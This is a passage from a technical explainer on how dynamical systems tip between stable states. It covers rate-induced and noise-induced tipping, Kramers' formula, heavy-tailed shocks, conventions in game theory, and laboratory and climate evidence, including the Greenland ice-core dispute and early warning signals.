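| Very fast | Recovers | The pulse ends before the system reacts |

The second row is a *safe overshoot*. How long one can last follows from the fold equation dx/dt = x² − μ, whose static threshold is at μ = 0. Let μ dip below zero to a depth d and come back along the parabola μ = at² − d. If √a = d, then x = d·t is an exact solution, since both sides of the equation equal d. This solution follows the stable state on the way in and the basin boundary on the way out, so it separates recovery from tipping. In this borderline case, μ is below zero for a time of 2√(d/a), which equals

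2/√d.

A dip to −0.01 can therefore last up to 20 units of time, while a dip to −0.04 can last only 10. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek take this law from work by Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, and find that it fits the untilted fold very well. With a tilt of 2, however, the speed needed for a safe overshoot can differ from the law's prediction by up to a factor of ten.

Some static thresholds leave more time to turn back after the system crosses them. One such threshold in the plant–herbivore model is a point where the equilibrium stays in place but small oscillations around it start to grow. The state then remains near the old equilibrium for a noticeable time, however slowly the driver moves. At a fold, this delay shrinks to zero as the driver slows.

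Reversing the driver can also come too late when no static threshold is involved. In the plant–herbivore model, fast pulses tip the system only after the driver has peaked, so reversing it immediately saves the herbivores. Slower pulses in the dangerous range start the collapse before the peak, so reversing the driver at the peak makes no difference.

Reversing the driver can itself cause tipping. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call this *return tipping* when the system would have survived had the driver stayed at its new level. It happens when the tilt runs the other way. In an example by Ritchie and colleagues, s = −4 and A = 1.5, and the driver has brought the system close to the static threshold, at λ = −0.1. The stable state is at 2.22. Moving the driver back to −0.5 to prevent a collapse takes it away from the threshold, but also raises the basin boundary to 2.79, above the present state. The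 system survives this move at r = 1 but collapses at r = 3.

So the fastest reversal is not always the safest, and an abrupt ban on a technology that people depend on might be an example. Whether the danger exists depends on the direction of the tilt, which has to be established separately for each system.

### Excursions that end where they began

Basin instability requires another state for the system to end up in. A system with only one stable state can still make the large temporary excursions that Wieczorek and colleagues call *reversible* tipping.

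The best-known example is the peat "compost bomb", which Wieczorek, Ashwin, Luke and Cox modelled in 2011. Microbes that decompose peat give off heat, and warmer peat decomposes faster. If the air warms slowly, the extra heat escapes and the soil loses carbon gradually. Above a critical rate of warming, the microbes produce heat faster than it can escape, and the soil heats up abruptly and releases a burst of carbon into the air. As its carbon runs down, the soil cools back towards its only equilibrium.

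To cover such cases, Wieczorek and colleagues replace the basin boundary with a more general *threshold*, a surface that separates states that return directly from states that first make a long detour. As before, if the old equilibrium lies on the wrong side of the new threshold, some path of the driver is guaranteed to cause tipping. Some systems have no exact surface, only a narrow zone across which the detour rapidly gets larger. The critical rate then depends partly on how large a detour counts as tipping.

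### Blurred and fractal boundaries

Hastings and colleagues note that the critical rate is not sharp when the original state is periodic or chaotic. In these cases, a higher rate can even be safer than a lower one. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* shows that stranger behavior is possible even when the original state is an ordinary stable equilibrium.

Its simplest example has one variable that changes in steps, on a landscape that shifts by a fixed total amount. When the rate of the shift is below about 0.771, the system always tracks, and above about 1.073 it always tips. In between, the two outcomes alternate in a fractal pattern. Near a rate of 0.962, two runs whose rates differ by one part in a billion end in different states. This happens because the state wanders chaotically in a region between the basins before it settles, so tiny differences on entry decide where it leaves. The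 same effect appears in the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example that was not designed to show it.

Better measurement helps less when the boundary is fractal. Halving the range of rates with an uncertain outcome then requires cutting the error in the rate by more than half, whereas cutting it by half is enough when the boundary is a single point. There is still a safe speed limit, because every rate below 0.771 is safe, but the outcome just above that limit can't be predicted.

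### Systems that start away from equilibrium

The basin test assumes that the system starts at its equilibrium. Real ecosystems are often recovering from a drought or some other disturbance. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* therefore asks what share of all possible starting states would end in extinction. The study simulated ten real networks of plants and their pollinators, with 22 to 95 species each. For every network, it took 100,000 random starting states from which all species would survive under fixed conditions, and then raised the pollinators' death rate at a constant speed r from κ_min to κ_max. The share of starting states that tipped followed

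Φ(r) = B·exp[−C(κ_max − κ_min)/r],

where B and C are constants fitted to each network. B is the share that tips when the change is almost instantaneous. In a simplified two-variable version of the model, it measures how much the extinction basin grows between the old conditions and the new ones, which extends the idea of basin instability from one equilibrium to all starting states. B ranges from 0.07 for a South African network to 0.88 for one in Argentina.

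For the Argentine network, C is 0.12 and the death rate rises by 0.18, so the formula gives:

| Speed r | Duration of the change | Share of starting states that tip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 18 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 180 | practically none |

The study concludes that even slow change can be catastrophic, and that tipping is avoidable only if the rate of change falls practically to zero. The first claim is reasonably well supported. In the model, a change that takes 18 units of time still tips a tenth of the starting states, though it is slow compared with the species' basic growth time of about 3 units.

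The second claim is too strong. According to the fitted formula, the share rises most steeply at a speed of about 0.011, not at zero, and below about 0.003 it is less than one in a thousand. "Practically zero" here means a change spread over 60 or more units of time. The percentages also weight every starting state in the basin equally, including those right next to the boundary, so a network near its equilibrium would usually have better odds.

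### A checklist for claims of rate-induced tipping

Any claim that a system has tipped, or will tip, because of the speed of change should have answers to these questions:

- What are the state and the driver, and what path does the driver take? Does it later stop or turn back?
- What evidence is there of a basin boundary or a comparable threshold? Without one, there is at most a graded rate effect.
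- Does the old equilibrium lie outside the new basin? A yes makes tipping possible for some timing of the driver. A no excludes it only in the simplest systems.
- Would the same total change, made more slowly, have left the system in its original state? If not, the cause may be a static threshold, and slowing down would only delay the shift.
- If the driver stopped now, would the system recover?
- Where did the system start, and had an earlier shock already displaced it?

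## How shocks carry a system out of its basin

In noise-induced tipping, the old equilibrium remains stable, so random disturbances that pushed the system out of its basin may eventually push it back. Hastings and colleagues note that a system with several stable states then stays in each for a finite time and moves among them. If the noise never stops and has no upper limit, tipping is certain in the long run, so it is more useful to ask how long it is likely to take.

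### One large shock or many small ones

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ is a convenient test case. Its landscape, V = x⁴/4 − x²/2, has two equally deep hollows, with bottoms at x = −1 and x = +1, and a crest between them at x = 0. The relaxation time near either bottom is 0.5.

Suppose the system rests at −1. A single upward shock larger than 1 pushes it past the crest, and it settles at +1. A smaller shock has no lasting effect. Only the distance to the boundary determines how large a shock is needed, because the shock ends before the pull towards equilibrium can act. Hastings and colleagues call this *shock tipping*, and their most dramatic example is the collision of a large body with the Earth about 65 million years ago.

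Two shocks close together can tip a system that would recover from either one alone. Suppose each shock raises the state by 0.6. The first takes it to −0.4, and it starts to fall back. The second tips the system if it arrives within 0.54 units of time, before the state has fallen below −0.6. If the gap is longer, the system recovers from both. The strength of the pull now matters, because it determines how much of the first shock remains when the second one hits.

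Continuous noise is the limit of very many, very small shocks. The standard model is

dx = −V′(x)dt + √(2D)dW.

Over a short time Δt, the pull moves the state by −V′(x)Δt. The noise adds a new random amount each time, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 2DΔt, where D is the noise intensity. At D = 0.05, the state usually stays within about 0.16 of the bottom, so the crest is more than six typical deviations away. No single disturbance comes close to covering that distance, so the state escapes only through a run of pushes mostly in the same direction, close enough together that the pull cannot undo them.

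### Kramers' formula

The average time until the system reaches the other hollow is approximately

T ≈ 2π/√(V″(a)·|V″(b)|) · e^(ΔV/D),

where a is the bottom of the hollow, b is the crest, and V″ is the curvature of the landscape. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, traces the exponential part to work on chemical reactions by van 't Hoff and Arrhenius. Eyring and Kramers later supplied the factor in front. A full proof for systems with several variables came only in 2004.

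The exponential contains the barrier ΔV, the height of the crest above the bottom, divided by the noise intensity. This exponential usually has the largest effect on the wait. The factor in front is a time set by the shape of the landscape, and a flatter bottom or crest makes it longer. In the double well, the barrier is 0.25 and the curvature is 2 at the bottom and −1 at the crest, so the factor in front is 2π/√2, or about 4.4.

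| Noise intensity D | ΔV/D | Mean wait | Chance of tipping within 100 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 54 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 660 | 14% |
| 0.025 | 10 | 98,000 | 0.1% |

Halving D squares the exponential factor. The first halving in the table makes the mean wait 12 times longer, and the second makes it nearly 150 times longer. A modest error in the estimate of D can therefore make a system that tips routinely look like one that practically never does, or the reverse.

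The formula is an approximation for D much smaller than the barrier. For one variable, Berglund also gives an exact integral. At D = 0.1, the integral gives a mean wait of about 66, compared with 54 from the formula. At D = 0.025, the two differ by only about 4 percent.

The last column of the table relies on the fact that, when noise is weak, individual waits follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of surviving for s times the mean wait is e^(−s). About 37 percent of systems outlast the mean wait, and about 1 percent tip within the first hundredth of it. Berglund's sketch of the proof divides time into long intervals and treats each as a fresh attempt to escape, with the same small chance of success. Surviving for a long time therefore does not make a system safer or bring it closer to tipping, though it is evidence that the escape rate is low.

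If the hollows have different depths, the system spends most of its time in the deeper one. With barriers of 0.25 for the shallower hollow and 0.5 for the deeper one, and D = 0.025, the exponential factors are e^10 and e^20, so leaving the deeper hollow takes roughly 22,000 times as long.

### The likeliest way out

A noisy system can cross the barrier in endlessly many ways, but when noise is weak, nearly all escapes follow almost the same path. Freidlin and Wentzell worked out how to find it. Their theory gives every path a cost, which is zero if the path simply follows the pull and grows with the pushing that the noise has to do. In the notation used here, the cost is

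S = ¼∫(dx/dt + V′(x))² dt,

and the chance of a path close to the given one is roughly e^(−S/D). When D is small, even a slightly more expensive path is far less likely, so the cheapest one dominates.

For a system with a landscape, a little algebra finds the cheapest path. The cost can be rewritten as

S = ¼∫(dx/dt − V′(x))² dt + ΔV.

The integral cannot be negative, so the action, which measures how unlikely a path is, is at least ΔV for every path to the crest. It comes arbitrarily close to ΔV if dx/dt = +V′(x), so the most likely escape follows the system's ordinary recovery from the crest in reverse. The chance that each attempt succeeds is therefore about e^(−ΔV/D), which explains the exponent in Kramers' formula.

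Along this path, the noise has to push twice as hard as the pull. Half of the push cancels the pull, and the other half moves the state uphill as fast as it would slide back down without noise. A slower climb would need less force at each moment but for longer, and a faster one would need so much more force that the shorter time would not make up for it.

The climb is quick. In the double well, the path from −0.9 to −0.1 takes about 3 units of time, compared with a mean wait of 98,000 at D = 0.025. During the wait, the system fluctuates near the bottom and makes many small excursions that fall back, with no gradual progress towards the boundary. It then leaves in one unusually persistent run of pushes.

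In a system with several variables, the escape route usually crosses the lowest pass on the basin boundary. Berglund notes that a broader pass shortens the wait before escape, because more of the neighbouring paths also lead out. If the system has no landscape V, the quasi-potential mentioned earlier is the suitably scaled minimum action needed to reach each state, where action measures how much forcing from noise a path requires. Hastings and colleagues note that the path out then generally differs from the path back, and that a modified action predicts the most likely path better when noise is weak but not vanishingly so.

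### When shocks have heavy tails

All of this assumes that large shocks are extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve, but in many systems they are more common. A standard model is *Lévy noise*, in which the frequency of shocks larger than u falls as u^(−α), with α between 0 and 2. If α is 1.75, a shock ten times as large is only about 56 times as rare.

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, proved what this does to the wait. Let w be the distance from the equilibrium to a boundary on one side, and let s set the scale of the shocks. For small s, the mean wait is

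T ≈ α·(w/s)^α.

The barrier does not appear in the formula. The proof separates the noise into small and large shocks. The small ones hardly move the state, and the large ones are so far apart that the system has almost always returned to the bottom before the next one hits. Escape therefore takes a single shock larger than w, and the formula gives the average time between such shocks. *Lévy noise drives an exponential acceleration in transition rates within metastable systems* (2025) calls this route "leaping", in contrast to the gradual climb under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

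The two kinds of noise respond very differently to the same change. Take the double well, where w = 1, and make every shock half as large:

- Under Gaussian noise, halving the shocks divides D by four. If D falls from 0.1 to 0.025, the mean wait rises from 54 to 98,000.
- Under Lévy noise with α = 1.75, the mean wait becomes 2^1.75, or about 3.4, times as long. If s falls from 0.1 to 0.05, it rises from about 98 to 330.

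Doubling the depth of the double well without changing its width raises the mean wait before escape from 660 to about 49,000 under Gaussian noise with D = 0.05. Under weak Lévy noise, the wait stays almost the same, because a stronger pull towards equilibrium is little protection against a shock that crosses the whole basin at once.

The *mean* waiting time is a power of the shock size. This is sometimes summarised as "waiting times follow a power law", which is easy to misread as a claim about individual waits. Those follow an exponential distribution when the noise is weak, as they do under Gaussian noise.

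Large shocks also change a system's long-run behaviour. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich, in *Metastable Behaviour of Small Noise Lévy-Driven Diffusions*, consider landscapes with several hollows. Under weak Gaussian noise, a system stays vastly longer in the deeper of two hollows than in the shallower one. If large shocks occur in both directions, the system keeps moving between the hollows, and the time it spends in each depends on their widths, not their depths.

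*Barrier crossing driven by Levy noise* finds the power law in simulations at low noise intensity, but at intermediate intensity the escape time depends on the ordinary, medium-sized shocks. The bigger practical difficulty is identifying which kind of noise a system has, because a record of everyday fluctuations can give a good estimate of their typical size but contain too few large shocks to show how quickly the tail of the distribution falls off.

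### Chance deviations and social conventions

Social scientists have used the same mathematics to study how a population switches conventions, such as its currency, standards or rule of the road. A convention is a stable state if each person does best by following it as long as most others do. The noise comes from people who deviate by mistake, from ignorance, or to try something new.

Foster and Young (1990) introduced the central idea, stochastic stability, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Biologists had called a behaviour evolutionarily stable if it could withstand a small, isolated group of deviators. Foster and Young objected that disturbances keep coming and can accumulate. They called a state *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as deviations become ever rarer. Such a state corresponds to the deeper hollow under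 Gaussian noise.

In a simple game, ten colleagues each choose between an old and a new file format. Two people who work together get a payoff of 1 each if both use the old format, 2 each if both use the new one, and nothing if their formats differ. If a share p of people use the new format, its average payoff is 2p and the old format's is 1 − p. The new format is better once p exceeds one third, which is the boundary between the two basins.

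In each round, everyone picks the format that would have given them the higher payoff against the previous round's choices, except that each person has an independent 5 percent chance of picking the other one. The old format starts as the convention. The group switches to the new format only if at least 4 of the 10 people deviate in the same round. The binomial probability of that is about 0.001 per round, so the mean wait is about 970 rounds. The group switches back only if at least 7 deviate in the same round, which takes about 12 million rounds on average. In the long run, the new format is the convention more than 99.99 percent of the time.

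*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) prove general results of this kind. In Young's model, people respond to a random sample of recent choices, so deviations from several rounds can combine. In both models, for games with two players and two options, the stochastically stable convention is the one that takes more deviations to overturn, which may not be the one with the higher payoff. Suppose hunting hares always yields 3, while hunting a stag yields 4 if the partner joins in and nothing otherwise. Stag hunting is then worthwhile only if more than three quarters of people do it. About a quarter of the population can therefore overturn it by deviating, whereas overturning hare hunting takes about three quarters. Both models therefore predict hare hunting in the long run, although everyone would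 be better off hunting stags.

The weakness is how long these transitions take. In a group of 100 with the same payoffs and the same 5 percent chance of deviating, 34 people must deviate in the same round to establish the new format. The mean wait is about 8 × 10¹⁸ rounds, or about 250 billion years at one round per second. A larger population needs more deviators, and because people deviate independently, the chance that enough do so in the same round shrinks exponentially with population size. Population size therefore affects the waiting time much as 1/D does in Kramers' formula.

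So a convention can be stochastically stable and still irrelevant to anything that happens within a human lifetime. The wait is also very sensitive to assumptions that nobody knows precisely. If each person's chance of deviating is 20 percent instead of 5, the wait for the group of 100 falls to about 1,400 rounds. It also falls if people respond mainly to their neighbours. Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that a small cluster of deviators can then tip the whole population, because the new convention spreads outwards from it. And if a single event makes a third of the population deviate at the same time, the deviations are no longer independent, and the wait depends on how often such large shocks occur.

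### Noise on top of drift

The two ways out of a basin that need no static threshold can also work together. The sliding landscape from earlier, dy/dt = y² − μ + r, has a critical drift speed of r = μ without noise. For slower drift, the corresponding landscape is V = (μ − r)y − y³/3, with its bottom at −√(μ − r) and its crest at +√(μ − r). The difference in height between them is the barrier:

ΔV = (4/3)(μ − r)^(3/2).

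The curvature at both points has size 2√(μ − r), so Kramers' formula gives a mean wait of

T ≈ π/√(μ − r) · e^(ΔV/D).

With μ = 1 and D = 0.1, the results are:

| Drift speed r | Barrier | Mean wait | Escape rate compared with no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.9 million | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 290,000 | 7 times |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 21,000 | 93 times |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 500 | 3,900 times |

Drift at half the critical rate would not tip the system on its own, but it makes escape about 3,900 times as frequent. Drift at a tenth of the critical rate makes escape about seven times as frequent. Slow drift lowers the barrier by approximately the drift speed times the distance between the stable state and the boundary. The escape rate depends exponentially on the barrier height, so even a small reduction makes escape much more frequent.

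In this example, slower drift makes escape less likely, even though the noise has more time to act over the same distance. If the landscape slides by a total of 10 units, the chance of escape during the slide is about 4 percent at r = 0.5, 0.2 percent at r = 0.25 and 0.03 percent at r = 0.1.

Noise thus turns the critical rate from a sharp limit into a range of rates over which tipping becomes steadily more likely. Hastings and colleagues describe noise as lowering the critical rate, which is a fair shorthand, although there is no new critical value below which the system is safe. Calling a speed safe therefore requires choosing an acceptable probability of tipping and a period over which to measure it.

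Kramers' formula fails when drift is fast, because the barrier is then no longer large compared with the noise strength D. It also assumes that the drift speed is constant. *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) therefore studies a driver that rises from 0 to 6 along an S-shaped curve. Without noise, the system tips when the rate parameter exceeds a critical value of 1/6. In simulations with noise, the probability of escape was small for slow ramps with weak noise and reached about 70 percent at the critical rate with D = 0.2.

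Ritchie and Sieber also looked for a way to calculate this probability without simulating thousands of runs. Kramers' formula fails near the middle of a fast ramp, when most escapes occur, because the barrier becomes too small. They tracked how the probability of each state changes over time in a strip around the noise-free path, and approximated it with a few simple shapes. With three shapes, the results matched the simulations well over most of the range up to a rate parameter of 0.14. At faster rates, the noise-free path itself repels nearby states for a while, and the method becomes unreliable. A simpler formula, which treats escape as a slow leak of probability, underestimated the probability of escape when more than about 20 percent of runs escaped.

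The joint effect is most important at intermediate noise levels. Very weak noise barely changes the outcome below the critical rate, while under strong noise many systems escape before or after the ramp, regardless of the driver. For long, gentle ramps, Ritchie and Sieber find that the intermediate range lies at D ≈ (top speed/total shift)^(3/2), up to a constant.

Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, used the shorter S-shaped ramp from the earlier example, whose critical rate parameter is 4/3. They ran 3,000 simulations at a rate of 1, three quarters of the critical value, with very weak noise (D ≈ 0.011). The system tipped in 193 of them (6.4 percent). Without noise, none would have tipped. With the noise but no ramp, the exponential factor in Kramers' formula is about 10⁵¹, so tipping in any of 3,000 short runs would have been virtually impossible.

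Slyman and Jones explain the difference by comparing the costs of the possible escape paths. The system can escape before the ramp, after it, or during it. Converted to the units used above, the costs are:

| Escape path | Cost S |
|---|---|
| Before or after the ramp | 1.333 |
| During a ramp with rate 0.5 | 0.171 |
| During a ramp with rate 0.75 | 0.057 |
| During a ramp with rate 1 | 0.014 |
| During a ramp with rate 1.1 | 0.006 |

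At a rate of 1, the ramp reduces the action of an escape, a measure of the noise forcing it requires, by a factor of about 100. An escape path during the ramp provably exists for every rate up to the critical one. The path passes midway between the moving equilibrium and the basin boundary when the driver is halfway through its change and moving fastest. In simulations, the runs that tipped clustered around this path.

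They report an expected time to tip of about 10 units with the ramp, against more than 10¹² without it. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the first figure averages only the runs that tipped and so doesn't measure how likely tipping is. Most runs at a rate of 1 never tipped during the simulation, so the 6.4 percent is the better measure of the risk.

Both studies used Gaussian noise, and heavy-tailed shocks should change the result considerably. Drift at half the critical rate reduces the distance from the state to the point of no return from 2 to 1.41. If α is 1.75, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich's formula implies that this makes escapes only about 1.8 times as frequent, compared with 3,900 times in the Gaussian example. Slowing the driver therefore greatly reduces escapes caused by the build-up of small disturbances, but does little to prevent those caused by rare shocks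 large enough to cross the basin in a single step.

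## What experiments and records show, and whether tipping gives warning

Everything so far rests on equations. Showing that speed tips a real system requires making the same change at different speeds and getting different outcomes. A laboratory experiment can do this repeatedly. A simulation can too, but its result holds only for the model. A historical record contains only one path of the driver and one outcome, so the effect of a slower change has to be inferred.

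For *The rate of environmental change as an important driver across scales*, Synodinos, Karnatak and colleagues searched the ecological literature and found only 22 studies that explicitly examined the speed of change, covering 30 cases. Tipping occurred in 85 percent of the cases about communities of species and 55 percent of those about whole ecosystems, while single organisms and populations mostly followed the change smoothly. The sample is small (p = 0.25) and mixes experiments, field observations and models. They also count nonlinear responses in general as tipping, a looser standard than crossing a basin boundary. They advise experimenters to test a range of speeds, because one slow and one fast treatment cannot locate a threshold.

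### A tube that bursts into sound

In *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2017), Tony, Subarna and colleagues blew air through a metre-long duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. Sound waves in the duct change how much heat the mesh gives off, and these changes strengthen the sound. At high enough power, this feedback produces a loud, steady tone, and the same instability can destroy rocket engines.

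When the team raised the power slowly, the duct stayed quiet up to about 828 watts. When they lowered it, the tone persisted until the power was 21 percent below that level. Between those two power levels, the quiet state and the tone are both stable.

To test the effect of speed, they held the power at about 716 watts and used loudspeakers to create a sound wave too weak to grow into the tone. They then switched off the loudspeakers and raised the power to about 770 watts in roughly a third of a second. The wave shrank at first, then grew into the full tone, although the power never reached the static threshold. When they raised the power slowly enough, the same wave died away.

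Their simplest model explains why:

dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵.

Here r is the loudness and μ represents the heater power. The quiet state is r = 0, and its basin boundary falls from r = 0.53 at μ = −0.2 to r = 0.23 at μ = −0.05. Suppose the system starts at r = 0.4 and μ rises from −0.2 to −0.05. The loudness decays while the boundary falls towards it. If μ rises at 0.003 per unit of time, the change takes 50 units and the sound fades before the boundary reaches it. At 0.02, the change takes 7.5 units, the boundary falls below the loudness, and the system tips. The critical rate is about 0.0128.

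Whether this is rate-induced tipping depends on how strictly the term is defined. The quiet equilibrium never moves or leaves its own basin, so there is no basin instability. Without the loudspeakers, the duct stayed quiet when the power rose. As in Yoshioka's population model, the driver moves only the basin boundary, so the experiment meets only the broader definition, which allows any starting state. Tony and colleagues acknowledge the difference by calling the effect "preconditioned". They also found that the critical rate falls as the initial disturbance gets closer to the boundary.

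The ramp is unlikely to have crossed the static threshold by accident, because an accidental crossing would also have started the tone in the runs without loudspeakers, and the tone did not start in those runs. The margin was small, however. The ramp stopped only about 58 watts short of the threshold, which varied with a standard deviation of 31 watts over 20 repetitions.

### Bacteria and a rising dose

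In 2013, Lindsey, Gallie, Taylor and Kerr published an experiment on whether bacteria survive an antibiotic better when the dose rises slowly. According to Macmillan's *Apply What You’ve Learned*, a textbook exercise based on their paper, they grew 1,255 populations of *E. coli*, moving each one repeatedly to fresh medium. All the populations started without the drug and ended at the same maximum concentration of rifampicin. They followed one of these schedules:

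| Schedule | When the drug reached its maximum |
|---|---|
| Sudden | Right after the first transfer |
| Moderate | Halfway through the transfers |
| Gradual | At the very end |

Populations were more likely to die out when the concentration rose suddenly, partly because a gradual rise leaves more bacteria alive, and each survivor is another chance for a useful mutation. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) gives the researchers' further explanation. Survivors of the gradual and moderate schedules carried several mutations, which the team tested separately using genetic engineering. Some helped only at low concentrations but made it easier to gain others that could save a population at the maximum. A population that goes straight to the maximum cannot take this two-step route, because the first mutation gives it no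 advantage there.

This experiment fits the definition better than the heated tube does in one respect. A population can persist at the maximum dose if it has had time to evolve resistance, but not without that resistance. The starting state is therefore outside the basin of the surviving state under the final conditions, and raising the dose to the same maximum more slowly can prevent extinction.

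But three schedules cannot establish a critical rate. Mutations are random, so speed changes the probability of survival, and that probability might change smoothly. The schedules also differ in exposure: the sudden populations spent almost the whole experiment at the maximum dose, while the gradual ones reached it only at the end. Some of the gradual survivors may have had less time to die. The genetic evidence is more convincing than the survival counts because a shorter exposure would not explain why certain mutations help only as stepping stones.

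Unlike the systems in the earlier equations, the bacteria could change their own structure, and doing so changed the conditions they could tolerate. The speed at which a system changes its structure is its *adaptation rate*, which is different from the speed at which it recovers from a disturbance. Fast external change can outpace adaptation, and can also remove the intermediate conditions under which partial adaptations are useful.

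*Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes* reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Most lineages whose drug concentration doubled at each step failed to reach the clinical threshold for resistance. For two of the drugs, the lineages that did reach it ended up about equally resistant under every regime. Speed may therefore have more effect on whether a population adapts than on how well adapted it becomes, although this comparison leaves out most of the lineages with the steepest increases.

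### Simulated oceans

The evidence on ocean circulation comes from models, because nobody can run this kind of experiment on the Atlantic itself. In 1997, Stocker and Schmittner raised carbon dioxide to 750 parts per million at different speeds in a simplified climate model. When it reached that level within about a century, the Atlantic's overturning circulation shut down permanently. When it rose more slowly to the same level, the circulation only weakened, because the ocean had more time to carry heat and fresh water down from the surface.

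In 2021, Lohmann and Ditlevsen did a similar test with a more detailed ocean model, adding fresh water to represent melting ice. The circulation could collapse even when the fresh water stayed below the level that causes collapse under a slow increase. They found no single critical rate, however, because the ocean's chaotic motion made the outcome irregular near the boundary between collapse and no collapse. Ritchie and colleagues say this boundary appears to be fractal.

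These simulations fit the definition of rate-induced tipping well, because they reach the same final level at different speeds and have different outcomes. Ritchie and colleagues found the same pattern in a much simpler model that divides the ocean into a few boxes. A slow increase in fresh water weakened the circulation slightly, while a fast increase to the same level stopped it. The agreement makes the mechanism more credible, but it does not give a critical rate for the real Atlantic.

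### A power surge after a football match

On the evening of 4 July 1990, England lost a World Cup semi-final on penalties, and electricity demand jumped when the match ended. The grid operator had prepared for high demand but had not allowed for extra time and penalties. Ritchie and colleagues describe the evening as a near-blackout and argue that the danger came from the speed of the increase, not its peak, because controllers had too little time to react.

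This reading is plausible, but the event is weak evidence of rate-induced tipping. The grid did not fail, so there was no tipping to explain. The record also doesn't show whether the grid came near a basin boundary, or whether the same rise spread over an hour would have been harmless. The surge was also unexpected in its timing, and controllers who had known exactly when the match would end might have coped with an equally fast increase, so surprise may have mattered as much as speed.

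Ritchie and colleagues support their reading with a model of a power grid. When demand rises slowly, the voltage stays close to its equilibrium. Faster increases to the same level cause a blackout, even though that level is below the static threshold. If demand falls again afterwards, the result depends on how quickly it falls:

- After the slowest reversal they show, the grid still blacks out.
- After a faster one, the voltage drops temporarily and takes a long time to recover.
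- After the fastest, there is no noticeable disruption.

The model therefore shows that a grid can tip because of speed alone, but it is too simple to show that the English grid nearly tipped this way in 1990.

### A bead held by light

Noise-induced tipping has a much cleaner laboratory test. In 1999, McCann, Dykman and Golding used two focused laser beams to trap a bead less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Each beam creates a hollow, and collisions with molecules in the surrounding liquid occasionally knock the bead from one to the other. By recording the bead's motion, they measured the shape of the landscape in all three dimensions. They then used Kramers' formula for the mean wait to predict how often the bead would cross, and compared the prediction with the rate they observed.

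The predicted rates closely matched the bead's measured crossing rates over a wide range of barrier heights, and the researchers had not adjusted any quantity to improve the fit. This is strong evidence for the formula because they obtained the landscape independently of the predicted rates. But the experiment is an unusually favourable case, since the noise is thermal, so its strength follows from the temperature, and the bead crosses often enough to count the crossings. For a climate or a society, the landscape and the noise are both unknown, and the record may contain only a few transitions or none.

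The best-known attempt to identify noise-induced tipping outside the laboratory concerns the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland's ice cores. The argument depends on which warning signs should appear before a system reaches a static threshold.

### Why fluctuations grow near a static threshold

Near an equilibrium, a small disturbance y in a noisy system follows approximately

dy = −ky dt + √(2D)dW,

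where k is the recovery rate and D is the noise intensity. Noise adds 2D to the variance per unit of time, and recovery removes 2k times the current variance, so the variance settles at D/k. The correlation between two readings taken a time Δt apart is e^(−kΔt). As k falls, the system undoes each disturbance more slowly, so disturbances pile up and each reading looks more like the one before.

In the fold equation dx/dt = x² − μ, the recovery rate is 2√μ. For weak noise, the warning signs are:

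| μ | Recovery rate | Variance | Correlation of readings 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 D | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1 | D | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 D | 0.90 |

Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. A rise in variance alone is ambiguous, because stronger noise also raises variance, even when the equilibrium is as stable as before. In the simple model, stronger noise does not raise the correlation, so a rise in both is better evidence of lost stability than a rise in variance alone.

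Warning signs do appear in real systems. In *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system* (2016), Gopalakrishnan, Sharma and colleagues tested a heated duct like the one described above and found that the usual indicators worked with and without added noise.

Noise-induced tipping need not give any such warning. If the driver is constant, so is the landscape, and k does not change before the system escapes. Because the final climb is so short compared with the time before it, variance and correlation are on average no higher just before the climb than they were much earlier.

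The distinction is less sharp when a driver also makes the hollow shallower. Hastings and colleagues note that escape becomes more likely as a system approaches a fold, so slower recovery can indicate growing risk even if noise causes the final transition. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* also notes that statistical analysis can help detect precursors of noise-induced tipping. Such signals can show that escape has become more likely, but not when it will happen.

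### The dispute over Greenland

During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by around 10 degrees Celsius within decades, then cooled more gradually. In 2010, Ditlevsen and Johnsen searched a detailed ice-core record for the rise in variance and correlation that should precede a static threshold, and did not find it. They therefore ruled out a bifurcation and concluded that noise had probably caused the warmings, which would make such events very hard to predict.

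Cimatoribus and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2013. They analysed the periods before many warmings as a group and found weak warning signs. They argued that these signs fit a changing driver and a static threshold better than noise alone.

Neither argument settles the question. The absence of a signal is informative only if the record is long and detailed enough to have shown one. Each warming has only a short stretch of data before it, which could easily fail to show a real but weak signal. Combining events makes a weak signal easier to detect, but requires assuming that they had similar causes. A driver that changed too fast would also leave little trace in the record, so ruling out a slow approach to a threshold is not enough to show that noise caused the warmings.

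The same difficulty arises in medicine. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, cite work by Wilkat and colleagues that found no critical slowing down before human epileptic seizures. Wilkat and colleagues suspect that seizures result from a mixture of tipping mechanisms and may have no easily recognised warning.

### Less warning under fast change

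Pavithran and Sujith measured how speed affects warnings when a system does cross a static threshold. They used a heated duct that becomes unstable at about 600 watts and raised the heater's voltage at different constant rates. At 120 millivolts per second, the tone produced by the instability began only when the power was about 470 watts past the threshold. In the fastest runs, the tone began only after the power had reached its upper limit of 1,152 watts and was holding constant.

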